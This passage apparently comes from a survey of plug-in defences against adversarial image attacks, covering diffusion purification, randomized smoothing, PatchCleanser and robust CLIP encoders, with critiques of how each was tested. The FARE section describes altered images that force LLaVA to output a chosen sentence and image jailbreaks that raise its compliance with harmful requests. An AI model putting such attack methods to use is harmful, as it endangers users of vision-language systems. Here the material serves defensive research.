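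If very little noise is added, the denoising network has almost nothing to remove, so the image comes out nearly unchanged and still contains the attack. With a lot of noise, fine detail disappears first, then larger shapes, and the network fills the gaps with something plausible, which may be a different object. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* shows this happening to photographs that had not been attacked. After diffusion purification, a bubble had largely vanished from one picture, and a classifier labelled it an obelisk. In another, the texture of a terrapin had changed, and the classifier labelled it a mud turtle.

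Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first concerns the statistical distance (the KL divergence) between clean images and attacked images after both have received noise, and proves that this distance shrinks as the noise increases. The second limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean original. With high probability, the l2 distance between them is at most

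‖attack‖ + C₁ · √((1−a)/a) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/a),

where C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values and C₂ on the size of the network's output. The last two terms are zero without noise and grow as a falls, so more noise permits more damage.

Neither theorem shows that purification works. The limit in the second is never smaller than the attack, so it doesn't establish whether the purified image is closer to the original than the attacked image was. For CIFAR-10 at t = 0.1, the middle term of that limit alone is more than seven times the size of a full-budget l∞ attack. The evidence for a useful middle range of noise comes from experiments. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

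The best amount of noise also depends on the attack and the task. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1 against l∞ attacks and 0.075 against l2 attacks, while small spatial distortions required about 0.15. For larger photographs of faces, with an attack budget of 16/255, they used 0.4 and 0.5. Increasing t from 0.4 to 0.5 hardly affected a classifier that detected glasses, but for one that detected smiles, it raised robust accuracy from 55.73% to 59.12% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.78% to 87.62%.

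This weakens the claim that the defender need not know the attack. The diffusion model is trained without attacks, but the defender must still choose t, and the published values came from tests against known attacks. A defender facing unknown attacks must choose a compromise value. Nie and colleagues tried t = 0.125 in front of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 70.0% against l∞ attacks, 70.9% against l2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% against spatial distortions. Even with this imperfect choice of t, DiffPure was much more accurate than a network adversarially trained on l∞ attacks, which scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

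### DiffPure's results across classifiers

The main evidence that one purifier can serve several classifiers comes from the original DiffPure tests in 2022. The table compares an ordinary classifier behind DiffPure with the most robust network of the same architecture that was adversarially trained without extra data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

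| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 88.74% | 66.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% |
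| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% |

DiffPure's lead was largest on DeiT-S, at 7.68 percentage points. DeiT-S is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, whereas the other four classifiers are convolutional networks. Recipes for adversarially training convolutional networks do not carry over directly to transformers, but DiffPure needed no new recipe for DeiT-S.

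Nie and colleagues needed separate diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces, so "train once" means once for each kind of data. A company whose twenty classifiers all handle ordinary photographs might manage with one purifier, but a company that classifies X-rays, scanned documents and photographs would probably need several.

The attack in these tests was adaptive and serious by the standards of the time. Computing a gradient through 100 denoising steps normally takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues obtained it by solving a second equation backwards, which keeps memory use constant. Because the purifier is random, they averaged gradients over 20 runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). They also ran two versions of AutoAttack, one meant for random defences, and reported the lower score. Attacks on the whole system were much stronger than attacks built against the bare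 classifier, reducing accuracy on the smaller WideResNet to 70.64% rather than 89.58%. Using the full gradient also made the attack stronger, since BPDA had left accuracy at 81.40% at the same noise level.

Each robust accuracy figure comes from only 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The competing defences were tested on the same images, so the comparisons are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because adversarial training has since surpassed them on CIFAR-10 and later researchers found stronger attacks on DiffPure.

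Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version that used the same diffusion model. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They infer that randomness itself protects the classifier, and cite the theory of randomised smoothing, which can turn added noise into provable guarantees. The result is also compatible with RobustBench's objection that randomness may only make attacks harder to run.

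Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't undo changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are themselves sensitive to colour. They found that combining DiffPure with adversarial training works better than using either alone, so an owner who already has an adversarially trained classifier can still benefit from adding a purifier.

### Three later designs

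Later designs try to keep more of the image or to avoid running a large generative model. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the noise where attacks are most likely to be. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the classifier's internal representation of the image rather than the pixels. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses no generative model. The table gives each team's own CIFAR-10 figures for a budget of 8/255. The teams did not run the same test, so the last column matters as much as the scores.

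| Defence | Classifier | Clean | Robust | Form of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | Lower score of the standard and random-defence versions |
| MANI-Pure | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.57% | 78.69% | Standard version |
| MANI-Pure | CLIP, large ViT | 94.14% | 92.19% | Standard version |
| CLIPure | CLIP | 95.6% | 91.1% | Its two PGD attacks, with gradients through the purifier |
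| ZeroPur | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.81% | 68.60% | Random-defence version |

#### MANI-Pure: noise placed by frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Huang and colleagues found that common attacks make most of their changes at high frequencies, where ordinary images have little content. DiffPure adds noise equally at all frequencies, so it damages the broad shapes even though most of the attack is at high frequencies.

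MANI-Pure splits the incoming image's frequencies into 8 bands and measures the average strength M of each. It gives each band a weight of roughly 1/M^γ, with γ between about 1.6 and 1.8. At γ = 1.6, a band with a tenth of another's strength gets about 40 times the weight. The method converts these weights back into pixels to map how much noise each pixel should receive.

MANI-Pure's denoising stage uses an earlier method, FreqPure. After each step, FreqPure restores the low frequencies to their strength in the incoming image and lets their phase, which determines where shapes lie, drift only slightly. The high frequencies come from the diffusion model. MANI-Pure takes 5 denoising steps, compared with 100 for DiffPure.

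Most of the improvement comes from FreqPure. With plain diffusion purification in front of CLIP, a vision-language model, clean accuracy was 86.52% and robust accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack was 85.55%. FreqPure alone raised these to 91.77% and 90.17%. Adding the new noise map raised them to 94.14% and 91.02%. The test used 512 images, so the last gain in robust accuracy is about four images.

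The scores also depend heavily on the classifier. Under the PGD attack, MANI-Pure scored 91.02% in front of CLIP but 61.32% in front of a WideResNet-28-10, although the WideResNet is the more accurate of the two without a defence. DiffPure shows the same pattern in Huang and colleagues' tests, with 85.55% in front of CLIP and 56.84% in front of the WideResNet. With CLIP, the attack lowered DiffPure's score only about one point below its clean accuracy. In the original DiffPure tests, only attacks that ignored the purifier did so little damage. The CLIP scores may therefore be high mainly because the attack was weak.

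Huang and colleagues say MANI-Pure has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, but this is their own comparison, since the leaderboard does not accept random purifiers. MANI-Pure also leaves low frequencies nearly unchanged, so an attack confined to them should be much harder to stop.

#### CLIPure: purifying the representation

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One part turns images into lists of numbers called embeddings, and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can do this for categories it was not specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of undefended CLIP to 0%.

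Zhang, Bi and colleagues argue that clean and attacked images are easier to tell apart in CLIP's embedding space than in pixels. The more successful version of CLIPure represents an ordinary image with the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a.", which names no object. It moves the image's embedding towards the phrase's embedding in several steps, considering only direction, not length. CLIP then classifies the result as usual. No step is random, and the method adds only 14% to CLIP's running time.

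On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, CLIPure reached 76.3% clean and 72.6% robust accuracy. Two adversarially trained versions of CLIP had 44.3% and 33.3% robust accuracy in the same comparison. Zhang, Bi and colleagues also tested CLIPure on 13 other datasets without training on any of them, and robust accuracy ranged from 26.1% on aircraft models to 99.4% on STL10, a set of everyday objects. No other purifier described here has evidence of reuse across so many tasks. However, CLIPure requires a classifier of CLIP's type, so it cannot protect an ordinary ResNet.

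It is hard to see how the method recovers the right label. Write u for the image's embedding, b for the blank phrase and t_c for the phrase naming class c. Every update mixes u with b, so the final embedding is αu + βb for some numbers α and β. The score for class c is then proportional to

α(u · t_c) + β(b · t_c).

The first part is CLIP's original score, multiplied by the same number for every class. In the second part, b · t_c is a fixed number for each class, whatever the image shows. As long as α is positive, purification can correct a mistake only if those fixed numbers happen to favour the right class. This effect seems too small to raise accuracy from 0% to 91.1%.

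Another result supports this. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues used updates that took the embedding's length into account, they struggled to get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet, even though those updates also only mix u with b. The normalised updates may mainly make the attack's gradients less useful. The team computed gradients through the whole procedure, which is the right test in principle, but an independent attack on CLIPure would be more informative than another benchmark.

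#### ZeroPur: no generative model

ZeroPur uses the classifier itself as the purifier. Blurring an attacked image tends to move its internal features back towards those of the clean image, but also removes detail that the classifier needs. Liu and colleagues therefore use the blurred copy only as a guide, in two stages:

1. Blur the image, then adjust the original's pixels so that its features become more like those of the blurred copy. Repeat several times.
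2. Note the direction in which the features moved, and adjust the pixels to push them further that way, with a penalty for changing the features too much overall.

Like PGD, ZeroPur uses the classifier's gradients to make small changes to the pixels, but its changes are meant to undo an error instead of causing one. The second stage is essential, because the first alone left a ResNet-18 with only 49.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both stages together gave 92.56% clean and 69.62% robust accuracy.

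The ImageNet test has a problem. Liu and colleagues report 63.77% clean accuracy and 67.42% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50. On the same images, a valid attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the images unchanged. Most likely, AutoAttack targeted the bare classifier and ZeroPur then purified the attacked images.

The team's BPDA test, which does include the purifier, gives much lower scores. With normally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, robust accuracy was about 40% for ResNet-18 and 34% for WideResNet-28-10. It was about 70% for classifiers trained on heavily blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered images, but a classifier without that training would have to be retrained. The strength of the blur also has to suit the classifier. A normally trained WideResNet had 91.81% clean accuracy at one setting and 35.95% with a somewhat stronger blur.

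ZeroPur therefore needs no generative model, but it depends more on the classifier and requires access to its weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its defence against strong adaptive attacks, and suggest adding a module that imitates diffusion purifiers.

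## The case for provable guarantees on a pretrained classifier

The robust accuracies of DiffPure, CLIPure and the other purifiers are measured with particular attacks, and a better attack may lower them. Some researchers conclude that we should trust a plug-in defence only as far as its robustness has been proved. They want a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label the classifier gives a particular image, however much the attacker knows.

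Proving such a guarantee directly for a large network is very hard. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, which are much too small for ImageNet. They improved an alternative, randomized smoothing, which gives a provable guarantee about a vote among many runs of the network and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

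### The vote and its radius

Smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, s = 0.5 is about 128 of the usual 255 levels, so the noise is much larger than the changes a small attack makes.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change while the attacker's change has an l2 size below

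R = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

To see why this holds, suppose the attacker shifts the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. All the defender knows is that the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the old cloud. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the worst one for the defender gives the winning label to exactly those points that become rarest after the shift, which are the ones furthest back from the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore a flat wall at right angles to δ, at a distance s · Φ⁻¹(p) in front of the original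 image. After the shift, the share of copies still behind the wall is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s ).

The winner's worst-case share of the votes stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the wall, at ‖δ‖ = R. In the example, an attack of size 0.8 leaves the winner with at least 77% of the votes. A real network can't lose more votes than in this worst case.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, which could be any network, two models in a row or a commercial service. The attacker may know everything about the defence except the noise, which the defender must draw afresh for each query. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without further information, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

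A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and allows for bad luck. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. At that level, these are the largest radii that a defender can certify with s = 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label:

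| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

The formula works for any classifier, but it guarantees almost nothing for an ordinary one. Adding this much noise to an image with thousands of pixel values makes it very different from the photographs the network was trained on. The votes scatter across classes, p falls below one half, and the formula gives no radius. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, but the main attraction of a plug-in defence is that it needs no retraining.

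*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser, then through the unchanged classifier, and the vote proceeds as before. The proof still holds because the two networks together form one classifier.

This denoiser has an easier task than a purifier, because it only has to remove noise of a known kind and strength that the defender added. If it does this badly, the certified radius shrinks or the system abstains, but any certificates the system issues remain valid.

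Salman and colleagues certified more images when they trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label than when they trained it to reproduce the original pixels, although preserving the label left strange artefacts in the restored pictures. This training needs gradients from the classifier. For a classifier they could only query, they used gradients from other networks instead, and the denoiser still worked. They also certified some predictions from the image-labelling services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they had never seen, but they tested only 100 images with 100 noisy copies each.

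The approach became much stronger when researchers stopped training denoisers specifically for it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three l2 radii.

| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
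| The same, with Salman and colleagues' denoiser, queries only | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with a denoiser trained on its gradients | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| Best specially trained models before 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary classifier behind a diffusion model | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

Part of the jump comes from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a 305-million-parameter network that was trained on extra data and had 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, they used the same denoiser with two classifiers and certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5 with a large vision transformer, but only 55.7% with a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

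### One denoising step

A diffusion model can remove noise of many different strengths, so the defender only has to tell it how much noise is present. In the notation used for DiffPure, where a is the share of the image's variance that survives, the matching rule is

(1 − a)/a = (2s)².

The factor of 2 comes from diffusion models using brightness from −1 to 1. For s = 0.5, this gives a = 0.5. The noise is then about three times as large, relative to the image, as the noise DiffPure adds on CIFAR-10, which helps to explain why certified defences lose more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' transformer scored 97.9% on its own and 88.1% with the denoiser in front of it, even at s = 0.25.

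DiffPure removes the noise it adds in many small steps, whereas Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image. The single-step result is blurrier, but classifiers do better on it because the usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and then replaces the detail lost to that noise with invented detail. A single step is also much faster, which matters when each image needs thousands of copies. A deterministic multi-step method raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on noisy images from 64.0% with the single step to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

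The single step works less well at high noise levels, where the model starts to predict the wrong object. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model.

### Results from 2025 and the price of not retraining

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figure at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, 74%, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They fine-tuned the classifier, so this isn't a plug-in result. They argue that the diffusion model always misestimates the noise slightly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Their method searches for the noise that produces the most misleading denoised images, then trains the classifier on those images, much as adversarial training does with attacks.

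Their comparison gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by leaving the classifier unchanged. With the same denoiser, the unchanged classifier reached 62% at radius 0.5 and 40% at radius 1.5. Fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images raised these to 68% and 49%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised them to 74% and 56%. The test used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by about 9 points. The unchanged classifier's 62% is also lower than Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, partly because the network is smaller and the test used more noise.

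*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already made progress at larger radii, reporting 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, against a previous best it gave as 36.0%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does avoid retraining. The method starts from pure noise and uses a diffusion model to build an image over 20 steps, each of which reveals a little information about the real image. A result from differential privacy limits how much an attacker can influence the whole sequence, and gives the same radius formula as before. With s = 1.5, the best version correctly classified 46.8% of 250 ImageNet images without abstaining, against 38.4% for Carlini and colleagues' method. With s = 1.0 it was slightly worse, at 60.4% against 62.0%. These figures are for a radius of zero, so they don't show how many images the method certifies against an actual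 attack. For an untouched classifier at radius 0.5, the 71.1% from 2022 still looks like the best result.

### Thousands of runs for each image

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A diffusion model adds to this time. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 small CIFAR-10 images per second on a fast GPU, so 100,000 copies of one image would take about two minutes.

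An owner could certify a test set once to learn how robust the system is, then use a shorter vote in daily service instead of certifying every input. With only 100 copies, the vote took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and gave 65% accuracy. But it abstained on 12% of images, and an attacker who stays just inside the true radius can make the vote close enough to force many more abstentions. Against a content filter that sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, forcing abstentions could itself be a successful attack.

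Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep a certificate for each image but weaken what it promises. They replace most of the sampling with a cheap test, such as whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test although an attack has changed their label. At an l2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet:

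| Method | Runs per image | Share of images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.11% |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.35% |

Fifty of the 51 runs are used to choose the label, and the other is used for the certificate. The 5% limit is an average over images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed for any particular image or class. I wouldn't rely on the average if attackers choose their images, since they can look for ones that the test wrongly approves.

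Two other proposals replace the sampling itself. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates it once so that the predicted radii hold with high probability. The second network learns the votes of one classifier, so an owner of twenty classifiers would presumably need twenty such networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy under one type of noise falls only from 84.3% to 76.1% as the l1 radius grows from 0.5 to 3.0, whereas the best earlier method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. These results need checking, because the smoothing proof requires a lower bound on the real network's votes, and a linear approximation doesn't supply one by itself.

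### Small radii in one measure

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that certified radii are too small to matter, because many larger changes are still invisible to people. Shpilevskiy and colleagues, whose own research is on smoothing, concede that it certifies robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

More noise gives larger radii but fewer correct votes. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, smoothing with s = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0. With s = 1.0, it certified only 50.0% at radius 0.5, but 29.5% at 2.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses s separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method smooths and certifies it too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This takes about 60% more computation and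 improves ImageNet results by 17.1% at radius 1.0, but it requires training a model to choose s.

The choice of measure causes a bigger problem. The full 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 has an l2 size of about 1.74, which exceeds the example certificate's radius of 1.16. That certificate covers changes of only about 5/255 to every value. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require a p of about 0.99975 and roughly 27,000 copies that all got the same label.

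Larger images make this worse. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 4/255 gives a total change with an l2 size of about 6.1. The 71.1% figure is for an l2 radius of only 0.5, which is reached when every value changes by about a third of one brightness level, so it can't be compared with DiffPure's ImageNet results, which are for the 4/255 budget.

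Defenders can reply that a certificate gives a minimum. It covers every attack within its radius, including any not yet discovered, and attacks beyond the radius may fail too. Defenders can also change the noise. Salman and colleagues point out that uniform noise gives l1 certificates if the denoiser learns to remove it. This still gives certificates for only one norm at a time, and the problem isn't limited to smoothing. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, found that a CIFAR-10 network trained for l2 certificates had 0% certified accuracy against an l∞ budget of 8/255, and one trained for l∞ certificates had 6.0% against an l2 budget of 0.5.

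### A certificate that was wrong

A guarantee holds only if the system meets the proof's assumptions, and a sensible-looking improvement can break them. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one label gets 90% of the remainder, setting p = 0.9 is a mistake, because the proof is about all copies and only 9% of them were both kept and given that label. An attacker who moves the image also changes which copies are kept.

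In their simplest example, the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the certified radius in a released defence that filters by confidence. Counting the discarded copies in the total when estimating the vote shares fixes this without extra runs, and gives a smaller but valid radius.

### PatchCleanser

Smoothing is no help against stickers. A sticker covering 32 × 32 pixels that changes every value by half its range has an l2 size of about 28, far beyond any radius above. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, gives a different kind of guarantee for attacks confined to one region, however drastic the change there. Like smoothing, it leaves the classifier unchanged and works from its answers to altered copies:

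1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one will cover the patch completely, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If all these two-mask images get the same minority label, return it. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

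The final answer is correct if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. A wrong minority label can't pass step 3, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the mask that produced it already hides the patch.

With 36 masks, the classifier runs 36 times on an image if all the labels agree. Checking the guarantee for a labelled test image takes 666 runs, one for each mask and each pair of masks. The method uses no random noise, so the guarantee has no 0.1% chance of error. However, the classifier must work with parts of the image hidden, and the defender must decide in advance how large a patch to allow for. The masks don't protect against a faint change spread over the whole image.

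## The case for training robustness once and reusing it

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, largely because every network needs its own run. Some researchers want to do it only once, on a component that many classifiers share. This can be the encoder on which several models are built, or a preprocessor that treats images before they reach any classifier. The rest of each system stays as it was.

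The shared component isn't attack-agnostic, so it lacks one advantage of purifiers such as DiffPure. It learns from attacks that its developers chose, usually small l∞ changes.

### A robust encoder for many models

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them, are built on CLIP. Their developers freeze CLIP's image encoder and train only a connection to a language model, so any weakness in the encoder reaches every model that uses it. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to ruin the captions of one such model, OpenFlamingo, then gave the same altered photographs to another, LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 on ordinary photographs to 25.5 on the altered ones, although the two models use different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that a repair to the encoder could also reach every model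 that uses it.

An earlier method, TeCoA, adversarially trained the encoder to match ImageNet photographs with their class names. This distorted the embeddings of things outside ImageNet's categories. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the problem as overfitting and proposes training with better text. TeCoA also controls only the direction of an embedding, because CLIP ignores length when it compares images with phrases. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the length, so an encoder that changes it gives their language models unfamiliar input.

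Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It starts with two copies of CLIP's encoder, keeps one fixed as φ₀, and trains the other, φ, to lower the loss

L(x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where z is any image within the l∞ budget of x. The attack looks for the altered image whose embedding lies furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training pulls it back. The clean image is itself one of the allowed z, so a low loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their old values. A theorem in the paper limits the effect on classification. If an embedding moves by 5% of its original length, its similarity to any phrase, on CLIP's scale from −1 to 1, changes by at most 0.1.

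Training took two passes through ImageNet with a 10-step attack, which Schlarmann and colleagues estimate used about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Two passes cover about 2.6 million images, and each image takes 11 times the ordinary compute, so the total is equivalent to ordinary training on 28 million images, compared with the 12.8 billion processed in CLIP's original training.

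They then put the new encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else, and attacked the complete models. The table gives LLaVA's results on answering questions about images and writing captions, and CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The attack budget is 4/255. The caption score measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

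| Encoder | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 88.3 | 35.3 | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

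At the same training budget, FARE is about as robust as TeCoA and loses much less clean accuracy. TeCoA does better on ImageNet itself because it was trained on the ImageNet labels.

FARE reduces clean accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With the 4/255 version, accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on everyday objects, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. This may be because FARE preserves embeddings only for the kind of image it trains on, and ImageNet has few satellite pictures. A model's owner could presumably add unlabelled images from their own tasks to the training data.

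The encoder did best against attacks that try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with the original encoder, three times in 150 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and never with the one trained at 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing any mistake, so the encoder can resist these attacks and still have the low scores in the table.

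Robust encoders also reduced jailbreaks, in which an altered image gets the model to comply with harmful requests. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. The counts rose to 24 and 15 with changes of up to 16/255, and to 36 and 23 with changes of up to 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

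### A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, applied FARE to InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model that reasons at length before it answers. Its encoder isn't CLIP's, so they had to train a new robust one. They used one machine with four GPUs, a 2-step attack and batches of 24 images. The version they highlight took 4,500 updates, or about 108,000 images.

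The procedure needed some adjustment, so McDonald and colleagues added a separate loss term to protect performance on clean images and tried several attack budgets. Unusually, smaller budgets gave lower clean accuracy. They found that with a small budget, training mainly reduced the attack term, which was easy to lower, and did little to reduce the clean one.

The researchers tested whether longer reasoning helps a model withstand altered images. With the robust encoder, accuracy on attacked images rose significantly as the model reasoned for up to thousands of tokens (pieces of text). With the original encoder, it rose little. In one example, the image showed a weevil, and the robust model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout, and answered wrongly.

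LLaVA gave similar results when McDonald and colleagues asked it to choose among 30 labels. When the ordinary model described the image before answering, its accuracy on attacked images rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but this gain was not significant at their threshold. With a FARE encoder, the same step raised accuracy from 56.0% to 65.5%.

Both tests used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool a group of substitute models. The attacks were not designed for the robust encoders, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would do against an informed attacker.

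McDonald and colleagues also list results for Delta2-LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder adversarially trained from the start on web-scale data. Its developers used attacks again when they taught the whole model to follow instructions. Under attacks of 4/255, it answers 61.0% of the image questions correctly, compared with 23.0% for LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and 30.5% with the one trained at 4/255. Swapping only the encoder therefore gives at best about half the robustness of Delta2-LLaVA. Part of Delta2's advantage comes from work on the downstream model, which the reuse strategy is meant to avoid.

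### Preprocessors trained on attacks

A preprocessor can protect classifiers that have no encoder in common. The autoencoder that Vaishnavi and colleagues built in 2019 is an early example. An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. They placed theirs in front of a frozen classifier, ran PGD against the pair, and adjusted only the autoencoder's weights. To cover three classifiers, they switched between them at random during training. These are the CIFAR-10 results against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

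| Classifier | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, robust | Behind the shared autoencoder, clean | Behind the shared autoencoder, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 45.89% | 80.06% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 39.73% | 78.22% | 42.94% |
| Small network with four convolutional layers | 69.48% | 36.40% | 79.60% | 45.16% |

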